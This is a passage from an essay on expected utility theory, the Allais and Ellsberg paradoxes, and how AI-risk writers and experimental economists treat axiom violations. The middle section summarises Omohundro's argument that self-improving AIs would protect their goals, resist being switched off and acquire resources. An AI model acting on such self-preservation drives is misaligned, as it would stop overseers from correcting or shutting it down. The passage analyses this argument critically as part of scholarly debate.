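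The approach has uncovered a decision rule that researchers had not previously described. Lieder and his colleagues studied a task in which participants chose among gambles after clicking to reveal as many of the payoffs as they wanted, and had a computer derive the best strategy for it. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the best strategy was to look only at what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome and take the first that pays enough. A further experiment confirmed that people use this rule in the kind of problem for which it is optimal. In another set of studies, people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent.

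Lieder and Griffiths also cite models that derive prospect theory's distorted weights from limited attention. They suggest that psychologists should call something a cognitive bias only if it makes poor use of a person's mental resources, not merely because it violates expected utility theory. By that definition, the Allais pattern might not be a bias.

Some commentators who replied alongside the article suspected that such a theory could explain anything. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that, at the extreme, it is meaningless to call the brain optimal within its limits, because everything it does depends on its architecture. They added that people die taking selfies and that parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that researchers invoke limited time in one study, limited memory in another and limited attention in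 a third, with no rule for what counts as a limit.

Lieder and Griffiths answered that the strategy that works best on average can still fail badly at times, so isolated blunders do not refute their models. They described optimality as a tool for finding good models of the mind and denied that they were trying to prove people rational. They admitted that cognitive limits are hard to measure, which makes their models hard to falsify in practice.

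The theory makes testable predictions if researchers decide beforehand what the goals and environment are and how much weight to give the time and effort of thinking. People sometimes fail these tests. In simple perceptual tasks, for example, they gather more evidence than the optimal strategy requires. But if researchers keep adjusting the weight on time and effort until the behaviour comes out optimal, no result could count against the theory. Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising the assumptions when predictions fail, but they call this a double-edged sword and want independent measurements to constrain the revisions.

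Bounded optimality cannot settle the dispute over the axioms either, because it assumes expected utility. Another commentator, Matteo Colombo, asked what gives the standard its authority, and Lieder and Griffiths replied that its authority comes from expected utility theory. But one could just as well look for the program that scores best on Buchak's risk-weighted formula or on Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst case. Large worlds also remain a problem, since a designer who wants the best program on average must say how likely each environment is. So far, researchers have applied these methods only to laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure.

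Maximization then still holds as a claim about how well an agent's program performs overall. A program that serves the goal of maximizing expected utility may still make choices that violate the independence axiom, but these violations should become rarer as computation takes fewer resources and the stakes rise. Lieder and Griffiths report a similar trend in people who choose repeatedly between two uncertain rewards. They tend to divide their choices in proportion to the chances of success, but move towards always taking the better option as the money at stake increases. Violations should decline first in small worlds like Allais's, where a few lines of arithmetic give the exact answer. In large worlds, even a very capable agent may keep using rules that violate the axioms.

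## How rationalist and AI-risk writers adopted the error reading

In September 2007 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference about machines more intelligent than people, that advanced machines would get rid of such rules. He said that *Homo economicus*, the economists' ideal rational agent, is a poor model of human behaviour but will be "a much better description" of AIs (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007).

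Four months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk researcher who had spoken at the same event, wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that the usual pair of answers to Allais's questions was irrational. Many of the blog's readers later formed the rationalist community around LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky started in 2009. AI-risk writers came to accept both Omohundro's prediction about machines and Yudkowsky's judgement about people.

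### Machines that look for their own weaknesses

Omohundro started from a problem of forecasting. If a machine can rewrite its own program, knowing how today's version works may tell you little about next year's. He thought the theory of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage could fill the gap, but he did not want to rest his case on the appeal of their axioms. An AI with a complicated history has no obvious reason to obey somebody's list of axioms. It does have a reason to avoid waste, so he looked for a cost to any system that disobeys them. Omohundro's argument runs as follows:

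1. Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy to achieve, so a system does better with more of them.
2. A system has a vulnerability if it can use up these resources without any gain by its own standards.
3. Circular preferences are an example. An agent that would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive in circles and end up where it started.
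4. Choices with known odds, such as roulette, and with unknown odds, such as a horse race, can contain vulnerabilities too. A bookmaker may be able to offer bets that the agent accepts but that together lose it money whatever happens.
5. An agent with no vulnerabilities of these kinds must behave as an expected-utility maximizer.
6. A system that understands its own workings and can change them will look for its vulnerabilities and remove them.

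Allais's questions have known odds and Ellsberg's urns have unknown ones, so the fifth step covers both. Philosophers dispute whether people who give the usual answers can be led into a sure loss.

If the fifth step is right, it applies to people as well as machines. Only the last step distinguishes the two, and Omohundro explained it with a bird he had once watched. The bird took its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. In a world full of such bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring, and the habit would have died out. Evolution corrects irrational behaviour only in situations that occur, whereas a self-improving machine could consider situations that have never occurred and repair itself in advance.

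Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, extends the point to markets, where competitors punish only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. It adds that a machine has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

The lecture accompanied *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the paper that became the usual reference for the argument. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents. They will then protect those functions from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off because it could then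 play no more chess. The expected-utility claim is therefore a premise in an argument that AI is dangerous, which helps explain why people who worry about AI have cared so much about whether it is true.

Omohundro's account of human irrationality is weaker than his account of machines. In the 2007 talk he said that people's irrational behaviour is "always in situations that didn't occur much during our evolution", but he gave no evidence for "always". Precise percentages are recent, so his claim might explain the answers to Allais. It is a poor explanation of the answers to Ellsberg. Hunters and foragers dealt with unknown odds every day, and if disliking them had been harmful, natural selection had plenty of opportunity to remove the dislike. Perhaps it did little harm, or perhaps it helped, because a stranger who offers you a bet often knows more about it than you do. Either way, Omohundro's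 own reasoning gives some grounds for doubting that ambiguity aversion is a defect.

The economist Robin Hanson, who ran Overcoming Bias, also questioned the contrast between people and machines in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008). Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's forecasts treated AIs as little black boxes that resemble humans. Hanson replied that economists usually hear the opposite complaint, because their standard models contain agents who live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes. To a first approximation, he said, economists can't tell whether these agents are AIs or humans. He added that a better model of AIs would include their ability to copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds.

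Hanson was defending a simplification, because a model of wages or trade may work even if real people don't behave as it assumes. Omohundro needed a stronger claim, that a self-improving machine's actual choices will come to satisfy the axioms. One can agree with Hanson and still think that people and machines will always violate the axioms, as long as the violations make little difference to the economy.

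### Three posts in January 2008

Yudkowsky wrote about the Allais paradox on three consecutive days, from 19 to 21 January 2008. He changed the prizes and the odds:

| Option | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% | $24,000 |
| 1B | 33 in 34 | $27,000 |
| 2A | 34% | $24,000 |
| 2B | 33% | $27,000 |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Yudkowsky called this the Allais paradox, slightly modified to make the calculation easier. But it is the common-ratio form, in which the chances of winning in 2A and 2B are 0.34 times those in 1A and 1B. Some defences of the usual answers to Allais's original problem, such as Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, don't cover this form.

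In the first post, Yudkowsky wrote that Allais "initially defended" these preferences and took them to reveal a flaw in the theory rather than in human psychology. He attributed Allais's view to its date, 1953, two decades before the heuristics-and-biases program got going. He also argued that such preferences deserve distrust because the feeling that a certain $24,000 is worth something extra is evidence about how human minds work, and only indirectly about which choices are rational.

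The history is wrong on several points. Allais continued to defend the preferences. He answered his critics at great length in 1979, and in his 1988 Nobel lecture, nine years after prospect theory, he still explained the choices by a preference for security near certainty. Savage had published the error reading in 1954, before Kahneman and Tversky, and Allais knew of it and rejected it.

The warning about intuitions doesn't depend on the history, but it applies to both sides. The independence axiom also owes much of its appeal to the intuition that a coin toss you can't influence shouldn't affect your choice. Yudkowsky answered that the axiom has another kind of support, because people who violate it can be made to pay. In his demonstration, a person pays a penny to switch from A to B and another to switch back after a die roll has made the prize certain. His case against the usual answers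 therefore rests much more on this argument than on psychologists' findings.

Many of Yudkowsky's readers were not persuaded. Some proposed that certainty has a utility of its own, and others that the argument works only for repeated bets, not for a single offer. In *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had not expected this response, and suggested that knowing more of the heuristics-and-biases literature would have helped readers. He explained that people in experiments tend to defend incoherent preferences even when the preferences are silly.

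His main example came from an experiment with gamblers in Las Vegas. Many people prefer a safe bet, such as a 95% chance of winning $4, to a risky one, such as a one-in-three chance of winning $18, with small losses otherwise. Yet they ask a higher price to sell the risky one. One gambler priced a bet at 550 points, then agreed that he would rather have the other bet, which he was willing to sell back for 401. The researcher pointed out that these choices put her 149 points ahead. The gambler laughed, admitted his reasoning "isn't so good" and said he had no qualms about it.

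This gambler is a good example of someone defending an inconsistency without giving a reason, but his inconsistency differed from Allais's. He ranked the same two bets one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them, so his ranking depended on how the researcher asked. Likewise, in another of the post's examples, people avoid a gamble when it is described as a possible gain and accept it when it is described as a possible loss. Like Tversky and Kahneman's lung cancer example, these cases don't carry over to Allais's questions, which offer different gambles.

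Yudkowsky was also writing without his books, which he had packed for a move. He recalled an experiment in which a drop from 100% to 99% mattered more to people than a drop from 80% to 20%. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for money in 1992, the drop from 80% to 20% lowers the decision weight by about 0.35, while the drop from 100% to 99% lowers it by about 0.09. The certainty effect is real, but Yudkowsky described a much stronger version than this curve supports.

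He did allow that a person who wants the warm feeling of certainty may pay for it, just as people gamble in Las Vegas for fun. But he was criticizing people who claim to care about the result. He asked readers to imagine 24,000 lives in place of $24,000, and asked whether they would give up one life to throw the switch and another to throw it back.

### What a maximizer would choose

The post also gives a simple way to find the consistent answers. Multiply the comparison between 1A and 1B by 34 and rearrange it, and you have to weigh these two quantities:

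u($24,000) − u($0)

33 × [u($27,000) − u($24,000)]

A person should take 1A and 2A if the first is larger, and 1B and 2B if the second is larger. Yudkowsky suggested treating utility as the logarithm of a person's total wealth, and added that someone whose assets would double with another $24,000 should take the A options.

That advice does not follow from the logarithm. For someone who owns $24,000, the first quantity is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The second is 33 times the logarithm of 51/48, or about 2.0, so this person should take the B options. With logarithmic utility, the certain $24,000 is the better choice only for someone whose total wealth is below about $550. The slip does not affect the argument about consistency, but it shows how strongly a certain prize attracts people, and that justifying this choice within expected utility theory requires far more than ordinary caution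 about money.

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote *Allais Malaise* to clear up readers' misunderstandings. Like Savage, he objected only to choosing 1A together with 2B. A person who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should take 1A and 2A, while a millionaire should take 1B and 2B.

In a comment below that post, Yudkowsky added what he considered by far the strongest argument for the other side. If you know for certain that you will receive $24,000 in five years, you can borrow about $18,000 today at 6% interest and count on paying it back. If you have only a 97% chance of getting the money, the same loan could ruin you. Certainty therefore has value because it lets you make plans.

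He thought he had never seen this argument before, but economists had been working on it for years. Mark Machina showed in 1984 that an expected-utility maximizer who must make plans before learning how a gamble turns out can seem to violate the independence axiom when choosing among gambles. As Yudkowsky noted, the argument doesn't justify the usual answers when the prize is paid at once. But most important payoffs in life come after a delay, so a habit of putting extra value on guarantees may serve people well, even if it misleads them in a laboratory.

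### Why the error reading caught on

The best documented reason these writers adopted the error reading is that they took their evidence from people who already held it. Yudkowsky's first post cites two works, Allais's 1953 article and Kahneman and Tversky's paper on prospect theory, and his second refers readers to the heuristics-and-biases literature. None of the three posts mentions Ellsberg, or Slovic and Tversky's finding that most violators kept their answers after reading arguments on both sides.

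In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) cite the same sources, Allais together with Tversky and Kahneman, for the claim that individual people have incoherent preferences. They argue that this matters if someone builds an extremely powerful machine to satisfy human desires. No possible world satisfies preferences that contradict each other, so the machine might find it easier to rewrite the people who have them.

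As a possible solution, Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that each person may contain a "hidden" utility function. They propose that the brain has several systems for valuing things. The deliberate one plans towards goals and may be fairly consistent, but older and cruder systems interfere with it, making people's actual choices inconsistent. A machine could then serve the deliberate system and disregard the rest.

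Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people may have a utility function hidden by cruder decision systems. Allais's problem is a hard case for this idea. If the crude systems cause the usual answers, A and D, we should expect people to drop those answers when they deliberate. Those who deliberate and still choose A and D either have no hidden utility function or have one that deliberation fails to reveal. A designer who corrects their choices anyway is applying the independence axiom without having found it in their values.

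A second explanation is that people who gather on a blog called Overcoming Bias probably find it easy to believe that a strong intuition is a bias. The community's vocabulary may have helped too. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, a primer for readers interested in AI risk, says that instrumental rationality concerns achieving your goals "or, more formally" maximizing expected utility, and that this is "also known as 'winning'". Anyone who accepts this definition has to regard a violation of expected utility as a way of losing. But Allais denied that achieving one's goals means maximizing an average, at least for a single gamble with a fortune at stake.

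This explanation is conjecture, and some of the evidence goes against it. The comments under Yudkowsky's posts contain most of the standard defences of the usual answers, including regret, distrust of the stated odds, the difference between one bet and many, and the effort of calculating. Many of his readers argued with him, although they had come to the blog to learn about bias.

Expected utility already seemed natural for machines, because of how AI had traditionally been designed, before anyone worried about self-improvement. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes maximizing expected utility as a perspective that economics and AI share. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, uses Israel's missile defence system, Iron Dome, to show why engineers might want it. Stopping one rocket takes two interceptors at $50,000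 each, and many rockets are so inaccurate that they will land harmlessly in a field. The controller has to weigh the harm a rocket is likely to do against the cost of stopping it. Omohundro writes that people may be irrational about such things, but that a designer with lives at stake will want to come as close to rational economic behaviour as possible.

A designer has good reason to avoid the Allais pattern in such a system. Suppose one improvement raises the chance of stopping one kind of rocket from 99% to 100%, and another, at the same price, raises the chance of stopping an equally common and deadly kind from 10% to 12%. Over a thousand rockets of each kind, the first stops ten more and the second stops twenty more. A designer drawn to certainty would choose the first, and ten more rockets would land than with the second. The example is persuasive because the system makes the same kind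 of decision repeatedly, so averages determine the result, but it applies less well to a machine that makes one enormous decision.

Not everyone in this tradition judged the human answers harshly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, treats expected utility as the norm for rational agents, and its third edition (2009) presents both paradoxes as evidence that people depart from that norm. But it also suggests that someone who takes $3,000 for certain instead of an 80% chance of $4,000, giving up $200 on average, may simply be willing to pay that much to avoid the risk of losing and feeling like a fool. On that view the usual answers to Allais need not be irrational, a position closer to that of Yudkowsky's commenters than to his own.

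The self-improvement argument is the easiest to trace to its source. In a talk, Omohundro gave the example of a driver who circles between three cities, and four months later Yudkowsky paraphrased it in *Zut Allais!*. Kahneman and Tversky's experiments might show that people make mistakes, but they give no reason to expect that machines won't. Omohundro's argument gave one, so AI-risk writers could accept every experiment on human violations without changing their view of advanced AI.

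Finally, these writers needed some way to predict machines that did not yet exist. Omohundro asked what tools could help people look into the future, and called it fortunate that economists had already developed one. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. If so, human behaviour is a poor guide to how an artificial mind would act, and a general theory of rational agents is an attractive substitute. The need to predict such machines is well documented. I am guessing that it made people less critical of the theory, based on the timing and on how readily the argument spread.

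Bostrom's own argument shows that predicting how an AI will behave doesn't require the axioms of expected utility. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and he separates it from any fuller kind of rationality. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this man is irrational, because he could be extremely intelligent either way. Bostrom adds that an agent could even be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". He predicts that agents with many different goals will try to survive and keep those goals, because this helps them succeed. An agent that gave the usual answers to the Allais problem would have the same reasons to survive and keep its goals.

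### Why human violations cannot settle the question

Omohundro claims that as a system gets better at examining and changing itself, its violations of the axioms should become rarer and eventually vanish. People can't rewrite their own brains, and evolution stopped far short of that point, so his theory would lead us to expect people to violate the axioms. Finding that they do is therefore not evidence for or against it.

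In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used human behaviour to test Omohundro's thesis. They reasoned that if an AI could have any motivation that a person can have, people should show the drives that Omohundro predicted for AIs. Yet people are not expected-utility maximizers, they seldom work on their own rationality, and some deliberately avoid doing so. One reader objected that a maximizer would also give up some rationality for pleasure if it cared more about the pleasure. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, later listed "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weaknesses of the theory.

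The most relevant people are those who can see a violation in their own choices, could easily change those choices and decide not to. They examine their choices on a small scale, as Omohundro expected machines to do, but they keep the violations he expected machines to remove. Their decisions are stronger evidence than a large number of first answers to a questionnaire. They still can't refute a claim about machines, because a more capable reasoner may see a drawback that these people missed.

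A proof that an agent can violate the axioms without ever exposing itself to a guaranteed loss would also count against the claim, because the agent would then have nothing to repair. So would a machine that can inspect and rewrite how it chooses, recognizes a violation, and could easily remove it, but keeps it. A steady rate of violations in increasingly capable systems would be less direct evidence against the claim, because capable systems do not necessarily modify themselves.

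Self-improvement might also stop early or never start. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual reasons people have to fear a more capable AI apply to AIs too. A machine that builds a better version of itself may build one that does not share its goals. If Salib is right, Omohundro could be correct about the limit of self-improvement and machines might still stay far from it.

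The cost of computation raises a similar problem. Omohundro gives a formula for the number of steps that a straightforward calculation of the best action takes, where N is the number of moments at which the system acts, S the number of things it can sense and A the number of actions open to it:

N × S^N × A^N

With ten of each, this comes to 10²¹ steps, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second about 32,000 years. Omohundro concludes that real systems must approximate, and that as their resources grow they will move through a series of designs, from fixed responses to learning to deliberation and finally to full rationality. But because the number of steps grows exponentially, no practical computer can reach full rationality in a rich environment. The claim about the limit may be true, but we can't use it to predict which violations will remain in the machines people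 build.

### Dissent from within

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it nearly certain that an AI *could* turn itself into a maximizer, a weak version of Omohundro's thesis. They were much less sure of the stronger version, that it very likely *would*. Besides the computation required, they gave three reasons why an agent might choose not to become fully rational.

A maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for any gain, however small. An agent that has no utility function and does not fully understand its own values might write down the wrong one and permanently lose something it cares about. It could reasonably decide that becoming a maximizer is too dangerous.

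An agent may also be exploitable in theory but lose very little in practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they do not usually lose money repeatedly to the same trick. An agent deciding whether to become a maximizer may not mind small avoidable losses, even though a maximizer would not tolerate them. A group of agents might also agree to give up some individual rationality to hold the group together.

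The point about small losses seems to me the most damaging of these, because it undermines the incentive to remove vulnerabilities. Omohundro's sixth step requires a vulnerability to do enough harm to justify the effort and risk of removing it, and that depends on how often anyone exploits it. Armstrong and his colleagues still thought the model useful. Economists use supply and demand curves without believing that anyone fits them exactly, and designers could likewise ask how a particular AI departs from Omohundro's model.

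Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reopened the question of whether to treat unknown odds differently from known ones in a series of LessWrong posts in 2014. He took seriously the worry that a limited reasoner's list of hypotheses may leave out the truth, but he argued against the maxmin rule and sided with expected utility.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel took the opposite approach in 2020 with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning meant for an agent that is smaller than the world around it. A standard Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and has good guarantees only if the true one, or something close to it, is on the list. No agent can hold a complete description of a world that contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complicated, so anyone designing an agent faces Savage's large-world problem.

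Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose an agent observes an endless string of zeros and ones in which every second digit is zero and the others follow no pattern the agent could learn. An incomplete hypothesis can specify the regular digits and leave the others open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, one for each way the open part might go. The agent chooses its policy by the maxmin rule, so it can show the Ellsberg pattern. When it updates, it also tracks what it stood to gain in situations that did not come about, which keeps its later choices in line with its original plan.

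Kosoy and Appel were designing an ideal for very capable agents, with AI risk in mind, and they arrived at a rule that breaks the sure-thing principle. They did not set out to vindicate the people who answered Ellsberg's questions, and none of this does so. But someone who thinks ambiguity aversion is obviously a human failing has to explain why it reappears in a rule designed for ideal agents.

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher at the institute, rejected the independence axiom outright in a series of posts on "geometric rationality" in late 2022. In one version of his proposal, an agent has several utility functions, which might stand for different people or for different parts of one person. The agent calculates an option's expected utility under each function and then takes the geometric mean of the results, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

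Suppose a couple must choose between two cities. Each partner gives their own favourite a utility of 1 and the other city a utility of 0:

| Option | Expected utility for one partner | For the other | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second city | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The couple is indifferent between the cities but would rather toss a coin than pick one, a preference the independence axiom forbids. Garrabrant explains that the toss is fair because it gives both partners a chance. But the partner who loses may want to toss again, so the couple has to stick to the plan they made beforehand. Allais similarly insisted on judging the whole gamble before any of the uncertainty was resolved.

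More recent work gives up other axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues, on safety grounds, for machines that leave some options unranked, which violates completeness, and whose utilities give some considerations absolute priority over others, which violates continuity. It leaves open how to build such a system.

Expected utility nevertheless remains the usual starting point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents two views of agency. The first treats agents as utility maximizers, and the paper gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as one reason for doing so. It also gives a reason that Omohundro did not rely on, which is that developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward scores their actions. But the paper calls the first view's assumption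 of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, and the second view treats agents as active predictors.

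## Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

AI-risk writers took the view that violations are errors from psychologists who had stopped testing it, though experiments can check its predictions. If violations are errors, people should reject them once they notice them, and should commit fewer of them when the problem is easier or the person choosing is more able. Several researchers tested the first prediction between 1968 and 1979, and economists have recently tested it again with real money and larger samples.

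### How common the violations are

The oldest violation rate comes from Allais himself. In 1952 he posted a long questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to a seminar in Paris. He analysed about a hundred replies but published the results only in 1979. On the famous pair of questions, 46% of respondents violated expected utility, and the rate was higher on his other examples. Mongin notes that Allais followed no rigorous principle in choosing respondents.

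In five experiments from 1968 to 1979, the rate of Allais violations ranged from 27% to 61%. Kahneman and Tversky found the highest rate. In their version, 82% of subjects took the certain 2,400, 83% took the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second question, and 61% did both. They had picked the numbers artfully, and Mongin considers the other results, which range from 27% to 42%, more representative. None of these experiments had more than 72 subjects.

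How often people commit violations depends a good deal on the numbers in the problem. In 1979, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson systematically varied the prizes and odds. They found that violations depended on the relative size of the prizes, not the absolute size, and that some persisted when no option was certain. The common-ratio form produced clearly more violations than Allais's original form.

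Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko later pooled 81 experiments and concluded that the paradox is fragile (*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, 2022). It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when subjects see a plain list of prizes and probabilities. It tends to reverse when the riskier options split their probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes.

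The result about large prizes is consistent with both views. Allais thought that people want security when a fortune is at stake, so he would expect the pattern to fade with small sums. But subjects who will never receive the fortune also lose nothing by answering carelessly, so their violations may be mistakes.

Random slips make the rates harder to interpret. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, discuss people who maximize expected utility with some noise, usually getting clear choices right but deciding close ones almost at random. In the common-ratio form, multiplying both chances by 0.11 also multiplies the gap in expected utility by 0.11. If someone takes the certain prize 88% of the time in the first question, then under the usual model of noise they take the safer option only 55% of the time in the second. They will show the Allais pattern in about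 39% of attempts and the reverse pattern in only 7%, even without any special taste for certainty.

Allais's original questions avoid this problem. Switching from B to A changes the probability of each prize by the same amount as switching from D to C, so the gap in expected utility is the same in both questions. Slips alone cannot explain why most violators choose A with D. The original form is therefore better evidence of a real departure from the theory, even though the common-ratio form yields more violations.

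Collecting more data does not reveal violations of expected utility if the questions cannot detect them. Lim and Strzalecki prove that when an experimenter draws prizes at random from a continuous range, the answers will almost certainly fit expected utility with some utility function, whatever people choose. The largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, choices13k, used such a method and contains no violations. If one also assumes that people prefer more money to less, 2,035 of its subjects could have violated the theory, and 414 did. There is no single rate at which people violate expected utility, because the rate depends on how many of the experimenter's questions can reveal a violation.

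### Arguing with the violators

MacCrimmon's 1968 experiment, the first in this series, used business people as subjects. They answered a variant of Allais's questions and then read two prepared answers, supposedly from other participants. One contained choices that fit expected utility, justified by a version of the independence axiom. The other contained the Allais pattern, justified by an appeal to certainty. The subjects wrote down which answer they preferred and why. After two more rounds, MacCrimmon interviewed them, and they moved towards the axiom during the interviews.

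The interviews are the weak point because a subject may hear a clarifying remark from the experimenter as an argument or a hint about the right answer. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky therefore replaced the interview with a further round of choices. Their 29 subjects answered hypothetical questions based on both paradoxes, read arguments for and against their answers, and chose again. In the final round, 17 of the 29 gave the Allais pattern.

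Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order with new subjects, who rated the same arguments before making any choices. These subjects tended to give higher ratings to the arguments on Allais's side, but their choices clearly followed expected utility. Anyone who wants to use reflection as a test has to decide which of these results shows what people really think, but Slovic and Tversky drew no conclusion about this.

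Also in 1974, Herbert Moskowitz presented the same problems in different visual formats and let his subjects discuss them with each other between two rounds of choices. MacCrimmon and Larsson had 19 subjects rate their agreement with general rules from zero to ten, but did not ask them to compare those ratings with their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, read this early work as showing that people often revise their choices towards the axioms, although they acknowledge that few did so in Slovic and Tversky's experiment.

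Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse have since repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with many more subjects and real payments. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Humphrey and Kruse's subjects did not systematically violate the sure-thing principle before reading Allais's and Savage's arguments, but did afterwards. The error reading predicts the opposite. The result suggests that the subjects found Allais's argument more persuasive.

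Other experiments let people revisit their choices without arguing about axioms, and Herweg and colleagues report that these mostly bring choices closer to expected utility. In a 2006 experiment on Allais problems by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker, choices converged on expected utility when subjects could both think again and see how their gambles turned out, but less so when they could only think again. This supports the view that violations are errors, since practice usually reduces mistakes. But playing a gamble repeatedly also draws attention to its average result, and Allais's defenders already accept that averages should guide people who gamble many times.

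Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball found the strongest evidence that the violations are errors. They asked people about risky retirement investments in several formats, including simple and compound gambles that the independence axiom links. They later showed them their own conflicting answers side by side. On average, people revised their answers in the direction the axiom requires. Nobody had presented the axiom to them, so deference to a rule cannot explain the change.

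### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck argued that earlier experimenters had never found out whether people wanted to follow an axiom in general, rather than just in one problem. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, for a three-part experiment.

In the first part, subjects considered 18 rules, which the experimenters presented as diagrams with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. Six were axioms, six were the opposites of those axioms, and six were meaningless. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A. For each rule, subjects decided whether to have a later choice determined by the rule or to make that choice themselves. Since a real payment might depend on the decision, they had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with. On average, about 85% accepted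 each axiom and about 10% accepted each opposite. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%.

In the second part, participants chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations. People who had accepted an axiom broke it as often as people who had not. Of those who accepted independence, 75% violated it at least once.

In the third part, each subject saw the rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. The screen matched the lotteries to the coloured circles and showed which choices would have followed the rule. Subjects could drop the rule, change their choices, do both, or leave everything as it was. The experiment did not present any of these options as the right answer.

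| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |

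The small remainder changed something but did not fit any of these groups. Consistency means giving the same answer when asked the same question again. Under the rule about irrelevant alternatives, if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Branch independence is the part of the independence axiom that typical answers to Allais's original questions violate. It requires that if two lotteries share a chance of some result, replacing that result with another in both should not change your preference.

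Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. When subjects resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted, they changed their choices 79% of the time and gave up the axiom 21% of the time. These figures are averages over six axioms, and the results differed greatly between axioms. Subjects readily corrected failures to repeat an answer, which nobody defends, but left almost half of their conflicts with the independence axiom unresolved.

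One of the independence questions closely resembles the common-ratio form of Allais's problem. People chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and then between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, 37 people who had accepted independence broke it here. Eleven of them, fewer than a third, treated their choices as the mistake and changed them. Another 21 left the conflict alone, four dropped the axiom, and one changed a choice without removing the conflict.

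The other two thirds did not necessarily all agree with Allais. People were even less willing to correct violations of stochastic dominance, although 90% had accepted that rule and breaking it is very hard to defend when the outcomes are money. In one question, the better lottery had a 90% chance of $9.75, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 5% chance of $1.25. The worse one had an 85% chance of $9.75, a 5% chance of $9 and a 10% chance of $1.25. Among subjects who had accepted dominance, 59 still chose the worse lottery, and 27 of them did not resolve the conflict after reading the explanation. Some of these people must have misunderstood the explanation or stopped paying attention, and the same is probably true of some who kept violating independence.

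Fatigue may also have contributed. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they met one for a given axiom and 40% the last time, although this difference could be due to chance. In another version, subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. The unresolved share in that version rose from 33% to 65%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on independence alone, with 500 participants. This time 75% accepted the axiom and 25% accepted its opposite. When people discovered that they had broken the rule they accepted, they responded as follows:

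| Rule accepted | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| The opposite of independence | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

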